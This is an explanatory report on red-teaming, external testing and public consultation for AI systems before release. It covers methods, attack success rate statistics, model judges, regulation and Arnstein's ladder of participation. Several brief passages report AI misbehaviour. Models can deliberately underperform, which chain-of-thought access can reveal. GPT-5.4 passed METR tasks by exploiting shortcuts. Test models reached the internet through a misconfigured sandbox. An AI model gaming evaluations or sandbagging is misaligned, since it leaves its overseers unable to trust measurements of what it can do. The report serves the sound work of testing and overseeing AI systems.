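# Red-teaming and stakeholder engagement before AI systems are released: how they are done and whether they work

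## What red-teaming, external testing and stakeholder engagement are

Red-teaming, external testing and stakeholder engagement are ways to look, before an AI system is released, for harms it could cause. Suppose a company has built a chatbot that answers questions about symptoms and medicines. A security tester on its staff spends a week trying to make the chatbot reveal other users' records or recommend a lethal dose. A government institute with early access measures whether the underlying model could help someone make a biological weapon. A patients' group reads sample conversations and objects that the advice assumes a doctor is easy to reach. It also warns that people with a chronic illness will confide in the chatbot every night without knowing who reads the logs.

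Each of them could do the job well and find nothing that the others found. The company could also read all the results and release the chatbot unchanged. The value of such work therefore depends on whether it finds harms that the company would otherwise have missed, and whether the company changes the product because of them.

### The practices and their neighbours

*Red-teaming* is a bounded exercise in which people or programs try to make a system behave harmfully, so that its owner can learn how it fails. They often target the system's *safeguards*, the measures that prevent or limit harm, such as training a model to refuse certain requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, and limiting who gets access. *What is Red Teaming?*, a paper from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, defines the term more broadly to include finding flaws in the data and infrastructure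 around a model. *STAR* (2024), a paper on red-teaming methods, uses the same definition but adds that the tester must intend to draw out bad behaviour, which separates red-teaming from ordinary use.

Not all practitioners accept that condition. Participants in a December 2024 workshop on AI testing, held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), generally agreed that red-teaming involves adversarial methods. But CSET (2025) notes that some red-teamers and researchers still apply the term to safety tests in which nobody plays an adversary. People also use it interchangeably with capability elicitation, which means testing a model to learn what it can do. For the health chatbot, capability elicitation would test whether the model can explain how a toxin works, while red-teaming would test whether a stranger can get that explanation past the safeguards.

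*External testing* is testing before release by people who do not work for the developer. They may act as attackers, which is also red-teaming, or take measurements, as the government institute does. An *embedded evaluator* is an outside assessor who works inside the developer with nearly the same access as an employee.

*Stakeholder engagement* means asking people who will use, operate or be affected by a system what could go wrong and what they would accept. It is called *public consultation* when it has a set procedure for collecting views and is either open to the general public or draws a sample from it. Testing cannot establish what people would accept, such as whether patients would tolerate an insurer reading their conversations with the chatbot.

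Developers also check their systems in other ways that are easy to confuse with these. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, the same for every model. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026), an interview study of 22 practitioners who build or reuse red-teaming datasets, distinguishes benchmarks of factual accuracy or task performance from these datasets, whose prompts are written to provoke failure. But a team that saves its successful attacks and reruns them on every later model has turned them into a benchmark. An audit compares a system, or a company's conduct, with a rule or claim fixed beforehand, such as a promise to delete a chatbot's logs after 30 days. Monitoring begins after release and continues as long as people use the product, whereas a red-teaming exercise examines the model at one moment. Beta testing,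 in which a small group gets the product early and uses it as it likes, is more open-ended than red-teaming. CSET recommends it as a supplement because it gives red-teamers information about how real users behave.

### From war games to language models

Red teams date from the early 1960s, when the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, ran simulations for the US military in which a red team represented the Soviet Union and a blue team represented the United States. The red team had to think like the enemy and so expose weaknesses in plans that the planners believed in. Robert McNamara, then Secretary of Defense, also used red and blue teams to debate which contractor should build an experimental aircraft.

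Computer security adopted the idea and made it more literal. A red team breaks into an organisation's network with permission, usually without warning the staff who defend it, and then reports how it got in. The result is clear because the attackers either reach the protected machine or don't. CSET describes red-teaming as fairly mature in cybersecurity but fuzzier in AI, partly because what it means to "break" a model depends on the context.

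In 2016 Microsoft had to take down its chatbot Tay after users provoked it into sending racist and sexual messages to more than 50,000 followers. The company had prepared for many kinds of abuse but overlooked this one. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) used Tay as an example of what hand-written tests miss, and proposed automating part of the search. They had one language model write questions for a chatbot built on DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter Gopher model, and used a classifier, a program trained to recognise offensive text, to flag bad replies. In the simplest version, the model wrote half a million questions, and 18,444 of them (3.7%) drew an offensive reply. That percentage is an *attack success rate*, the share of attempts that produce a response judged harmful. (The Frontier Model Forum's later summary wrongly counts all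 half a million questions as successes.) During the search, the chatbot also gave out real telephone numbers, including those of hospitals and suicide hotlines, and repeated private text from its training data.

In the other large exercise of that year, reported in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) paid 324 crowdworkers in the United States to try to make an AI assistant from the developer Anthropic behave badly in conversation. At each turn, the worker saw two replies and picked the more harmful one, and at the end rated the attack from 0 to 4. The researchers deliberately left "harmful" undefined and relied on the workers' judgement. They collected 38,961 attacks on models of three sizes, each with and without various safeguards, and published them all. A comparable earlier collection held about 5,000 conversations.

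Developers were soon recruiting specialists as well. In August 2022 OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to attack and comment on GPT-4. It eventually recruited 41, from fields ranging from nuclear risk to education. Their work was both red-teaming and external testing. OpenAI summarised the results in a *system card*, a document published with a model that reports its tests, risks and safeguards. Anthropic spent more than 150 hours over six months of 2023 with biosecurity experts who tested whether its model could help someone cause biological harm.

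Alvarado Garcia and colleagues argue that because red-teaming came from military and security work, testers still focus on harm caused by hostile people and pay less attention to harm suffered by people who aren't attacking anything. They cite Hofmann and colleagues, who found that language models assigned speakers of African-American English lower-prestige jobs and harsher criminal judgements than speakers of Standard American English. A tester who thinks only about intruders has no reason to check how the health chatbot responds to an ordinary patient who writes in African-American English.

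### From environmental assessment to AI impact assessment

Stakeholder engagement developed separately, out of disputes over roads, dams and housing, where people living beside a project often knew things about it that its engineers did not. In the United States, the National Environmental Policy Act, in force from 1970, required federal agencies to describe the environmental effects of major projects before going ahead. Later rules required them to publish drafts and respond to comments. Many other countries adopted some form of environmental assessment.

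European data protection law applied this procedure to computing. Since 2018, the General Data Protection Regulation has required organisations to assess the impact of high-risk uses of personal data in advance, and to seek the views of the people concerned "where appropriate". The EU's AI Act extends the procedure to AI, with an assessment that complements the data protection one.

Agencies that had to answer comments in writing could not simply collect them, but stakeholder engagement in AI has lost that requirement. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, reviewing earlier research, report that affected communities are often left out of safety evaluation or included only as tokens, and that developers who do consult them tend to take their views without giving them any say in the decision.

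### Who requires them

The EU has the most explicit rules. Under the AI Act's *Article 55*, providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk (the most capable models, whose failures could spread across the Union) must conduct and document adversarial testing "with a view to identifying and mitigating systemic risks". The duty has applied since 2 August 2025. The testing does not necessarily involve outsiders. Under *Recital 114* in the Act's preamble, evaluations can use "internal or independent external testing", as appropriate, and should be done in particular before the model first goes on the market.

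Providers may rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until a European standard exists. The European Commission directs the code's Safety and Security chapter only at the few companies that Article 55 covers. The chapter goes further than the Act on outside testing because signatories agree to have independent evaluators test their models, with exceptions such as when they cannot find a qualified one. Signing is voluntary, but providers that do not sign must show the Commission another adequate means of complying. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, describes the codes as having "limited legal effect".

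The Act's rights impact assessment does not require deployers, the organisations that use a system, to consult the people it affects. *Article 27*, as published on the European Commission's site, applies to deployers that are public bodies, private firms providing public services, or certain users in banking and insurance. Before first using a high-risk system, a category that includes AI for hiring, education and law enforcement, they must describe how they will use it, who is likely to be affected and how, what human oversight there will be, and what they will do if the harm occurs. They must then notify a supervisory authority. *Recital 96*, on the same site, adds only that deployers "could involve relevant stakeholders", including representatives of affected groups. Because the duty falls on the deployer, the assessment may come well after the developer has released the system.

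It also does not apply yet. The Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, moved the date for these systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The law firm White & Case points out in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) that the deferral covers only the chapter on high-risk systems, so the adversarial testing duty stands. Under these provisions, the EU currently requires a handful of developers to run adversarial tests on their own models but does not require anyone to consult the public.

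The main federal requirement in the United States was Executive Order 14110, which directed developers of the most powerful models to report their red-team results to the government. President Biden signed it in October 2023, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. In 2024, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards body, published voluntary guidance on generative AI that recommends both red-teaming and structured public feedback. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 requires large developers to publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments with each new frontier model. They must also state how far outside evaluators took part, though they can comply by stating that none did.

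### Added finding, uptake and coverage

A *finding* is a harmful behaviour, or a foreseeable harm in use, that an exercise records and reports. A long list of findings may add little, because the developer's other checks might have caught the same problems. An *added finding* is one that those checks would have missed before release. Establishing this requires comparing the exercise's findings with what the other checks would have caught.

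In earlier work, Ganguli and colleagues had tried a simple safeguard, a prompt containing examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversation, and it had appeared effective in static tests. But when crowdworkers attacked the models, those with the prompt were not significantly harder to break than those without it, a weakness the static tests had missed.

*Uptake* is a change that the developer makes, because of a finding, to the system, its safeguards, its release date or the decision to release it. Writers disagree about whether uptake is part of red-teaming. Ganguli and colleagues define red-teaming as probing a model and then updating it to avoid the harmful outputs, and they used the attacks to train safer versions. According to Anthropic's summary of their paper, the models that drew on this data were generally less susceptible to attack, although in the paper the most resistant type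 tended to stay harmless by being evasive. CSET holds that red-teaming measures security but does not improve it. Separating the finding from the repair, as CSET does, at least makes it possible to notice when a finding has not led to a repair.

Microsoft's work on Bing Chat, its first product to use GPT-4, shows how hard it can be to tell whether red-teaming findings change a product. More than 20 Microsoft specialists tested the model on its own, then more than 50 tested the product with its safeguards in weekly rounds. The second group started from the first group's list but found new risks, which Microsoft prioritized for investigation, though that alone does not show that the product changed. The Frontier Model Forum, which represents the companies whose work it describes, reports that the results informed the safeguards but does not name a specific change.

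*Coverage* is the share of a system's possible harms that an exercise could reveal. It can't be calculated exactly because nobody has a complete list of those harms, but there are often signs that a search was narrow. In the study by Ganguli and colleagues, about 50 of the crowdworkers produced some 80% of the attacks. Of the 115 who answered a survey, two-thirds had a college degree, twice the national share, and the researchers did not know what any of them were expert in. Perez and colleagues found the same problem in an automated search. When they trained the question-writing model to provoke offence as often as possible, it succeeded more than 40% of the time, but 78% of its questions contained the same word. Its success rate had risen more than tenfold because it repeatedly exploited one weakness.

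An exercise can therefore do well on one of these measures and badly on another. The security tester might find fifty ways into the health chatbot's records, and the company might close them all before release. That would be complete uptake, but the search would not have covered the patients' concerns. The government institute might test for a broad set of biological dangers but only confirm what the company's own tests had shown. The patients' group might identify a harm that nobody at the company had considered, but the company might still release the chatbot as planned.

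## How a red-teaming or external testing exercise is run

Developers have no standard procedure for red-teaming. *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (Ofcom, 2024), a discussion paper from the British communications regulator, lists this among the obstacles to good testing. Most exercises still go through similar steps, and OpenAI and Microsoft have described theirs in detail. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) explains how the company works with outside experts. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) draws on more than 80 operations by Microsoft's in-house team. Both papers come from the companies' own staff, so they are better evidence of how red-teaming is organised than of how well it works.

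### Deciding what to look for

OpenAI begins with threat modelling, which means listing and ranking what could go wrong. Ideally, each area of testing has a hypothesis about what the risk is, who or what poses it, and whom it threatens. OpenAI's staff usually choose the first areas because they have seen the early test results, and outside experts then narrow or widen the list. This saves time, but the experts start from the company's view of where the risks are.

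Microsoft's team starts from a possible harm and works back to the ways someone could cause it. Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that this is more likely to produce findings that matter in the real world than starting from testers' favourite attacks. The team asks what the system can do and where people will use it. A small model with little knowledge of chemistry may not need a weapons test. A model needs more care when it summarises patient records than when it helps someone write a story. Testers may also imitate users who are not hostile. In one operation, they played chatbot users in distress, including someone who had lost a loved one.

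The organisers also decide how narrowly to define what testers look for. An open-ended exercise can turn up a risk that nobody had listed, but its results are hard to add up. A targeted exercise, such as a search for content that promotes eating disorders, produces a clearer count, but the company learns little about other harms.

### Choosing the testers

The list of threats largely determines whom to recruit. For GPT-4, OpenAI gave priority to people from fields such as the natural sciences and cybersecurity. For the image generator DALL-E 3, it looked more for people who understood misinformation and bias. Before releasing GPT-4o, which can hold spoken conversations, OpenAI worked with more than 100 outside testers from 29 countries who spoke 45 languages, according to the company's entry in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*.

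Specialists can recognise a dangerous answer that a generalist would miss, and native speakers know how people phrase things in their language. The security firm ActiveFence had experts write more than 20,000 prompts in seven languages, and its Bengali hate-speech tests used the vocabulary of a particular nationalist movement. People without AI expertise can also be effective. When Snap, the company behind Snapchat, paid hackers to test its image tools, many got past the filters despite knowing little about AI, which surprised a member of its safety team. Experiments have since measured how much a tester's identity matters.

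Testing with outside experts costs more to organise and is sometimes ruled out by legal or commercial secrecy. Ahmad and colleagues add that seeing a model early gives experts with their own research or business interests an advantage over competitors.

Ofcom estimated the labour needed for a hypothetical social media service, used mostly by children, to test a chatbot for eating-disorder content. A team of one AI specialist, one specialist in the harm and ten technologists would need 143 person-days in total: 43 for planning, 55 for running 10,000 partly machine-written prompts, 30 for analysis and 15 for the report. The estimate excludes the cost of computing and of fixing any problems the team finds.

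### Choosing the version and the access

Testing an early model without safeguards shows what it might do if every protection failed, and leaves the developer time to respond. But early models are often harder to use and less capable than the finished product, and the findings may be out of date by release. A version with some safeguards lets testers check whether the model refuses dangerous requests. A nearly finished version also lets them test the filters around the model, though it may still lack the monitoring and account bans that protect the public version. Only the released product has all of these protections, but by then users are exposed to any problems the testers find.

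Some outside testers get more access than a chat interface provides. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reports that biology and cybersecurity testers tried GPT-5 both with and without safeguards. Several organisations could also read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, which can reveal that a model is underperforming on purpose. Such access requires strict security, and people disagree about how much access outsiders need.

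For gpt-oss, a model anyone can download, OpenAI asked outsiders to review its methods rather than run their own tests. Its staff had retrained the model to estimate how dangerous a malicious user could make it, and few outside organisations have the equipment to do this. Over several weeks, the reviewers studied the results and recommended changes, some of which OpenAI adopted. This approach gets expert criticism without repeating an expensive experiment, but the reviewers have to rely on data the company produced.

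### Seven forms of testing

Developers often use several kinds of tester. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI listed the American and British government institutes and three independent labs, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs, as testers of its o3 model. The government institutes are now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), respectively. The table compares the usual arrangements. Its figures for Google and GPT-4 come from Ofcom, and its contract terms for outside assessors come from OpenAI.

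| Form | Typical participants | Duration | Access | Pay | Who owns the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-house team | Security specialists and engineers on the staff | Weeks or months; at Google, usually one and a half to three months | Any version, including early ones | Salary | The company |
| Contracted experts | Scientists, doctors, lawyers, linguists | For GPT-4, 10 to 40 hours each over six months | Successive versions before release | For GPT-4, about $100 an hour | Usually the company, which controls publication |
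| Government institute | Technical staff of CAISI or UK AISI | No standard length | Early versions, sometimes without safeguards | Public salaries | Depends on the agreement; UK AISI publishes some reports |
| Specialist nonprofit | Researchers at METR or SecureBio | No standard length | Early versions, sometimes with the chain of thought | Fees or free use of the model, which some decline | Depends on the contract; OpenAI must approve publication |
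| Public event | Volunteers | Often a day or a few days | Usually a released model, through a simple screen | Usually none, sometimes prizes | Usually the organiser |
| Paid bounty | Freelance hackers and researchers | Until the programme closes | Usually the product as users get it | A reward for each accepted finding | Set by the programme's rules |
| Automated attacker | A program and the staff who run it | Hours or days, then repeated | Usually a programming interface | Computing and staff time | Whoever runs it |

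A bounty attracts many testers and pays only for results that meet its rules. OpenAI accepts reports that an outsider can hijack one of its agents, programs that act on a user's behalf, only if the behaviour recurs at least half the time. This filters out flukes, but it could also exclude a rare failure with serious consequences. A government institute can bring expertise that the developer lacks or wants to check its own against. OpenAI worked with a team of cybersecurity and agent specialists from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to look for weaknesses in products such as ChatGPT Agent.

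Automated attackers are now a commercial product. OpenAI's *Red teaming*, a page for software developers, recommends the open-source tool Promptfoo and offers a managed service to businesses. A small firm can run thousands of tests this way without hiring a red team, but it needs someone who can interpret the results.

### Instructions and sessions

Before a session, testers receive a description of the model and its safeguards, the priority areas, and directions for recording what they find. In exploratory work, OpenAI gives testers open-ended instructions. In more structured exercises, it names the threats and sets the report format, which makes results easier to combine but gives testers less freedom to follow unexpected leads.

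Testers may reach the model through an API, which lets them send prompts in bulk, or through the ordinary product, which shows them what a user would see. OpenAI has also built a screen that shows several replies side by side. This speeds up comparison, but if the screen resembles a data-labelling form, it can steer testers into narrow tasks. Testers usually record each prompt and reply, the type of harm, its severity and their reasons. Ahmad and colleagues expect this record format to need revision as conversations grow longer and models use more outside tools.

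Human testers can change direction mid-session when a reply surprises them, but they work slowly. Microsoft's team therefore built PyRIT, a free toolkit that varies prompts, sends them and scores the replies. Bullwinkel and colleagues credit it with letting them cover more risks, but they still want people to set priorities and judge difficult cases. Automated attackers, such as the one Perez and colleagues trained, also tend to repeat themselves. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) adds that the new attacks they do try often fail. OpenAI researchers have therefore rewarded an attacking model both for succeeding and for differing from its earlier attempts.

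When the system is an agent, the result depends heavily on how many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) it may use and what software surrounds it. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a UK AISI cyber test in which raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still improving at the highest limit. A low limit keeps a test affordable, but it can make a dangerous system look less capable than it is.

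Testers also have to contain the system. The security firm Irregular ran tests for OpenAI that were supposed to be cut off from the internet, but according to OpenAI, a configuration error gave the models access. Organisers have to check the isolation before a session, because a test of hacking ability could otherwise harm someone outside the test.

### Judging the outputs

After a session, someone has to decide which of the model's replies count as harmful. OpenAI's staff check whether an existing policy covers the example and, if so, whether the reply breaks it. If no policy applies, they decide whether to write one or change how the model should behave. During tests of GPT-4o, the model sometimes imitated the user's voice. A fraudster could exploit that, but it was also a malfunction, because the assistant was supposed to keep to a preset voice. Outside testers may disagree with the company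 about what is acceptable, but in this process the company decides, using its own policies.

A written policy makes judgements more consistent, as long as the test prompts match it. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examined ten prompts that another team had written as violations of OpenAI's rules on political activity. Answering one of them would clearly have broken the rules, but seven were borderline and two were harmless. Definitions of harm vary between collections of test prompts. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues note that HarmBench, a widely used set, has fixed categories such as violence and self-harm, while Anthropic's crowdworker data does not.

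Human raters often use a graded scale. ActiveFence's five-point scale separates a refusal from a reply in which the model failed to understand the request. Neither helps an attacker, but a more capable version of the model that failed to understand might comply. Raters also get tired, and one person told Ofcom that reviewers often reach saturation after about 20 hours. Microsoft's team had to bring in experts to judge replies in specialised fields such as medicine and weapons, because neither its own staff nor a language model could do so.

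Many teams now use a language model as the judge because people cannot read tens of thousands of replies. Bullwinkel and colleagues found this adequate for simple tasks such as spotting hate speech. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that models were better at recognising explicit harms such as violence than unsafe financial advice. The study measured how much judges agreed with themselves and each other, without a set of correct answers, so it can show that judges are unreliable but not always which verdict is right.

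Comparisons of model judges with human raters give mixed results. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) attacked four open models, kept the replies that a model judge had flagged as harmful, and had people rate 6,642 of them from 1 to 5. People rated only 1,437 (22%) at 3 or above, the threshold for harm. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless replies, but its counts and its description of the scores fit this reading.) Four other model judges did only slightly better on average than a coin flip. But because the first judge had flagged every reply, the sample probably contained unusually difficult cases, and it could not show how many harmful replies that judge had missed.

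A newer judge did much better in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026). Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a human annotator each assessed 185 replies in English, Chinese or a mixture of the two. They agreed strongly on whether a reply gave useful harmful content, with a kappa of 0.86 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect), though this compares the model with only one person. The two studies used different judges and different material, so a team that relies on a model judge needs to compare the judge's ratings with human ratings of replies from the team's own system.

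Human review can also overturn an apparent success. METR measures the length of the tasks an AI agent can complete by how long they would take a person. Its first estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours, according to OpenAI. Reviewers then found that the model had passed some tasks by exploiting shortcuts, and removing those cases cut the estimate to about 6 hours.

### Attack success rate

Suppose testers send the health chatbot 100 dangerous requests, once each, and a judge finds five of the replies harmful. The attack success rate is 5 ÷ 100, or 5%.

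Another team sends the same requests ten times each and counts a request as successful if any of its ten replies is harmful. If each try has an independent 5% chance of working, the probability of at least one success is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The reported success rate is therefore eight times higher than with a single try, even though the chatbot is no less safe.

Chouldechova and colleagues found this problem in published research. One study had reported that a new attack on a model succeeded 89% of the time and an older one 31%. For the new attack, the researchers had generated 392 replies to each request and used a scoring program to pick the most promising, while for the older one they had judged a single reply. With 392 tries, even a request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once. Chouldechova and colleagues also put 160 unaltered questions from another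 study to Llama 2, a small, older model, 50 times each. Taking the best of the 50 replies to each question, they got a success rate of 83%, close to the 88% that the study reported for its best attack. The comparison is only approximate because the judges were not identical.

Errors by the judge distort the rate as well. Let *a* be the true share of harmful replies, *t* the share of harmful replies that the judge catches, and *f* the share of harmless replies that it wrongly flags. The expected measured rate is then

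measured rate = *t* × *a* + *f* × (1 − *a*).

For the health chatbot, the true rate of harmful replies, *a*, is 5%. If the judge flags 90% of harmful replies and 10% of harmless ones, the measured rate is 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95, or 14%, and most of the replies counted as successful attacks are harmless.

A judge that is equally accurate on two systems can still make one look safer than the other. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, both systems give harmful replies half the time, and the judge classifies about 80% of each system's replies correctly. Yet the measured rates of harmful replies are 46% for one system and 60% for the other. These figures imply that the judge catches 76% of the first system's harmful replies and wrongly flags 16% of its harmless ones, compared with 90% and 30% for the second.

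Attack success rates from two exercises are comparable only if the requests, the number of attempts, the counting rule and the judge's errors are similar. A company that reruns an exercise after a repair can keep most of these fixed, but the judge's error rate may change if the repair changes the style of the replies. OpenAI recommends that reports from outside testers state what claim the test supports, which system and safeguards they tested, how many attempts they allowed and how they checked the result. Many exercises don't need a rate, because a single transcript is enough to prove that a failure is possible.

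### Ranking, repairing and retesting

Testers usually rate each finding as low, medium or high risk, or give it a numerical score, and explain the rating. The rating depends on more than how severe the harm would be. Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that the same harmful reply is probably worse when an ordinary user gets it by accident than when an attacker deliberately tries to get it. They repeat prompts to estimate how often a fault occurs. In a test for gender bias, they sent each prompt to an image generator 50 times and labelled the people in the pictures by hand.

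An expert told Ofcom that firms are less likely to act on a failure that takes more than 20 exchanges to produce, because ordinary users rarely go that far. But determined attackers may spend hours trying to produce one. OpenAI similarly notes that a low success rate can still matter when attempts are cheap. If an attack works once in 100 tries and each try costs ten cents, a success costs $10 on average.

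At Microsoft, the red team reports problems and the product team fixes them. Testers don't have to defend their own fixes, but decisions about fixes are left to people who have other work and a release date to meet. Some fixes are straightforward. When the red team found an outdated component in a video-processing service that could have exposed internal resources, the service's developers updated and isolated it. A model's harmful reply can't be fixed by replacing a single faulty part, so the developer may retrain the model or filter its inputs and outputs. Experts told Ofcom that firms can find this difficult and sometimes skip it in the rush to release.

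A repair can create new faults, so Microsoft put its Phi-3 models through repeated rounds of attack and repair. Each extra round takes time, but a company needs to test the model again after a repair to know whether the repair worked.

Finally, the team can turn its findings into tests for later versions. After outside testers found weaknesses in DALL-E 3, OpenAI had GPT-4 write many more prompts based on the ones they had used. A classifier, also built on GPT-4, checked whether the language model that passes requests to DALL-E 3 refused bad requests or rewrote them safely. Such tests take little time or money to rerun, but they measure only faults that resemble those already found, which is why Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that benchmarks cannot replace red-teaming.

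### Testers' working conditions

Pay for testers varies widely. The experts who tested GPT-4 reportedly earned about $100 an hour, while Anthropic paid its crowdworkers $15 to $20 an hour for the exercise that Ganguli and colleagues described. Both groups had to think up harmful requests and read the models' replies.

Red-teaming can be distressing. Anthropic has warned that even reading the attacks in its dataset, without the model's replies, can cause offence and anxiety. Ahmad and colleagues are especially concerned about testers from marginalised groups and call for informed consent, fair pay and mental health support. Microsoft recommends that testers be able to step away. Anthropic set up online spaces for crowdworkers to talk to each other, and Snap's testing platform blurred explicit images until the tester chose to see them. Automatic review reduces exposure further, but the team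 then depends on the automated judge's accuracy.

Both the law and developers can limit what testers do. In Britain, making or possessing child sexual abuse material is a crime even for someone testing a safeguard, so testers cannot check directly whether a model will produce it. People who test without the developer's agreement may also lose their accounts. *A Coin Flip for Safety* tested only open models, partly because of frequent account suspensions.

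Outside assessors who work with OpenAI sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI states that their pay never depends on the result. In one contract excerpt that OpenAI has published, testers may reuse their work for non-commercial research or teaching but need OpenAI's written approval before publishing. Confidential information includes the testers' own findings from unreleased models and the terms of the contract. In another published excerpt, most restrictions end after two years, and research on versions already open to the public is exempt. Under both, testers initially need OpenAI's permission to publish a fault they found in an unreleased version, even if the company has since fixed it. OpenAI says it reviews reports for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and METR, Apollo Research and Irregular have all published reports after this review.

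## How stakeholders and the public are consulted

Red-teaming needs a working model, but a company can consult people before it has built anything. At that stage, they can still influence what the system is for, or whether it is built at all. Once there is a prototype, they can react to something concrete, but fewer decisions are still open.

### Six forms of consultation

The main forms differ in who takes part, what the organiser shows them, what it asks and what it does with the answers.

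For interviews and focus groups, the project team usually picks the participants, often through its own contacts or an organisation such as a patients' group. It shows them a description, sketch or prototype and asks about their needs and worries. The team can follow up an unexpected answer, and members of a focus group can dispute each other's accounts. Afterwards the team sorts the comments into themes and decides which to pass to the designers, though participants may never learn which ones it chose.

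A company appoints people to an expert council for their knowledge or standing. For the health chatbot, it might choose doctors, a privacy lawyer and the head of a patients' charity. Council members can sign confidentiality agreements, so the company can show them unreleased designs and test results. The company usually keeps the right to ignore their advice. Experts may also speak for people who are hard to reach. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026), a study of public registers of municipal algorithms, recruited ombudsmen and civil society organisations because they protect or represent citizens. Ombudsmen learn about many citizens' problems through complaints, but they can miss those of people who don't know how to complain.

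A deliberative panel, also known as a citizens' jury or assembly, is a group of people chosen by lot to roughly reflect the population. The members hear from experts, discuss the trade-offs and write recommendations, which the organiser may or may not have promised to follow. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Yang and colleagues, 2023) traces this form to the criticism that polls don't allow for people learning new facts and changing their minds. *Going public* (Groves, Peppin and colleagues, 2023) cites examples from AI companies, including a citizens' jury on algorithmic decisions that Google DeepMind ran with the Royal Society of Arts, a British charity, and assemblies on climate misinformation that Meta held with a consultancy. Both companies' panels dealt with a broad topic rather than a product awaiting release.

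In an open call for comment, the organiser publishes a draft or a list of questions and anyone can reply by a deadline. Staff then summarise the replies and may revise the draft. Because nobody selects the participants, people with spare time, professional interests or strong opinions tend to dominate. *AI-Voyager* (2026), a paper about a tool for contesting AI rules, gives two examples from lawmaking: Regulation Room, which helped non-specialists comment on proposed US federal rules, and Finland's online collection of ideas for a law on off-road traffic.

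Online voting takes less effort. Participants see short statements, such as "The chatbot should delete my messages after a month", and agree, disagree or pass. Some platforms let them add their own. The organiser may recruit a representative sample or let anyone join. Polis, the software used in the Taiwanese consultation process vTaiwan, groups people who vote alike and identifies the statements on which the groups agree. Thousands of people can take part, but their votes don't show their reasons. If the organiser writes all the statements, participants can't express preferences that the statements leave out.

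Joint design involves participants the most. People who will use the system or be affected by it meet the designers repeatedly and help create the options. In a social robot project that Delgado and colleagues describe, the researchers interviewed participants, developed ideas with them and then checked the final designs with the community. *The urban right to AI* (2026) lists WeBuildAI, a 2019 project that used workshops with civic groups to design an algorithm for allocating donated food. The same chapter notes that many participatory projects depend on training, facilitation, translation and continued pay. Even committed participants can't make every decision. One researcher told Delgado and colleagues that a system for allocating resources might need 100 votes a day, so selected participants trained models to decide in their place.

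### Arnstein's ladder

Inviting people to a workshop doesn't necessarily give them any influence. Arnstein (1969), in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, ranked forms of participation by how much power they gave to people who otherwise had little. Her examples came from American federal programmes for poor neighbourhoods. She called the bottom two rungs non-participation, the next three tokenism and the top three citizen power. The table places the six forms of consultation on her ladder.

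| Rung | What happens | Forms that usually belong here |
|---|---|---|
| 8. Citizen control | Citizens run the programme | None, unless the owner hands over the project |
| 7. Delegated power | Citizens hold most of the decision-making seats | A deliberative panel whose decisions bind the owner |
| 6. Partnership | Citizens negotiate with those in power | Joint design with shared decisions |
| 5. Placation | Citizens advise, but those in power judge the advice | An advisory panel drawn by lot; an expert council that includes affected people; joint design in which the company has the final say |
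| 4. Consultation | Officials ask for opinions without promising to act on them | Interviews, focus groups, open calls and online votes |
| 3. Informing | Information flows from officials to citizens | None of the six; publishing a system card belongs here |
| 2. Therapy | Officials treat people's complaints as faults in the people | None of the six |
| 1. Manipulation | Officials use a committee to win support | An expert council that only endorses decisions |

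The same form of consultation can sit on different rungs of the ladder, depending on what the organiser has promised. Groves and colleagues put citizens' juries under citizen power, but if a company can set aside the jury's recommendations, the jury is only giving advice. They also rank surveys as non-participation, while Arnstein listed them under consultation. Expert councils fit the ladder poorly, because a council of professors could have a veto over the health chatbot without giving patients any more power.

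Arnstein describes a meeting in New Haven, Connecticut, where officials told 300 mostly hostile residents that they were taking part in planning. The officials then asked for a show of hands on each part of a finished proposal, including a health clinic, but gave residents no part in deciding what to vote on.

People's answers also depend on which options they know about. Repeated surveys had found that poor mothers most wanted small playgrounds, but Arnstein objected that most of the mothers had answered without knowing what else they could ask for. She argued that they might have ranked playgrounds lower if they had known that free health insurance was possible. Similarly, patients who see only two designs for the chatbot's privacy screen may choose one without realising that the company could stop storing their messages.

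A consultation on a low rung of the ladder can still be useful, because the ladder measures who holds power, not whether a consultation finds harms. In Denver, planners believed that residents needed consumer education because local shops were overcharging them. The residents explained that those shops also gave them credit and cashed their welfare cheques, so the two sides agreed to replace the education programme with new credit institutions.

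Arnstein acknowledged that the ladder was a simplification. She wrote that reality might have 150 rungs, and that neither citizens nor officials form a single bloc. For the health chatbot, some patients may want doctors to see warning signs in their messages while others want complete privacy, and giving patients more power would not settle which group should prevail.

### A formal procedure, step by step

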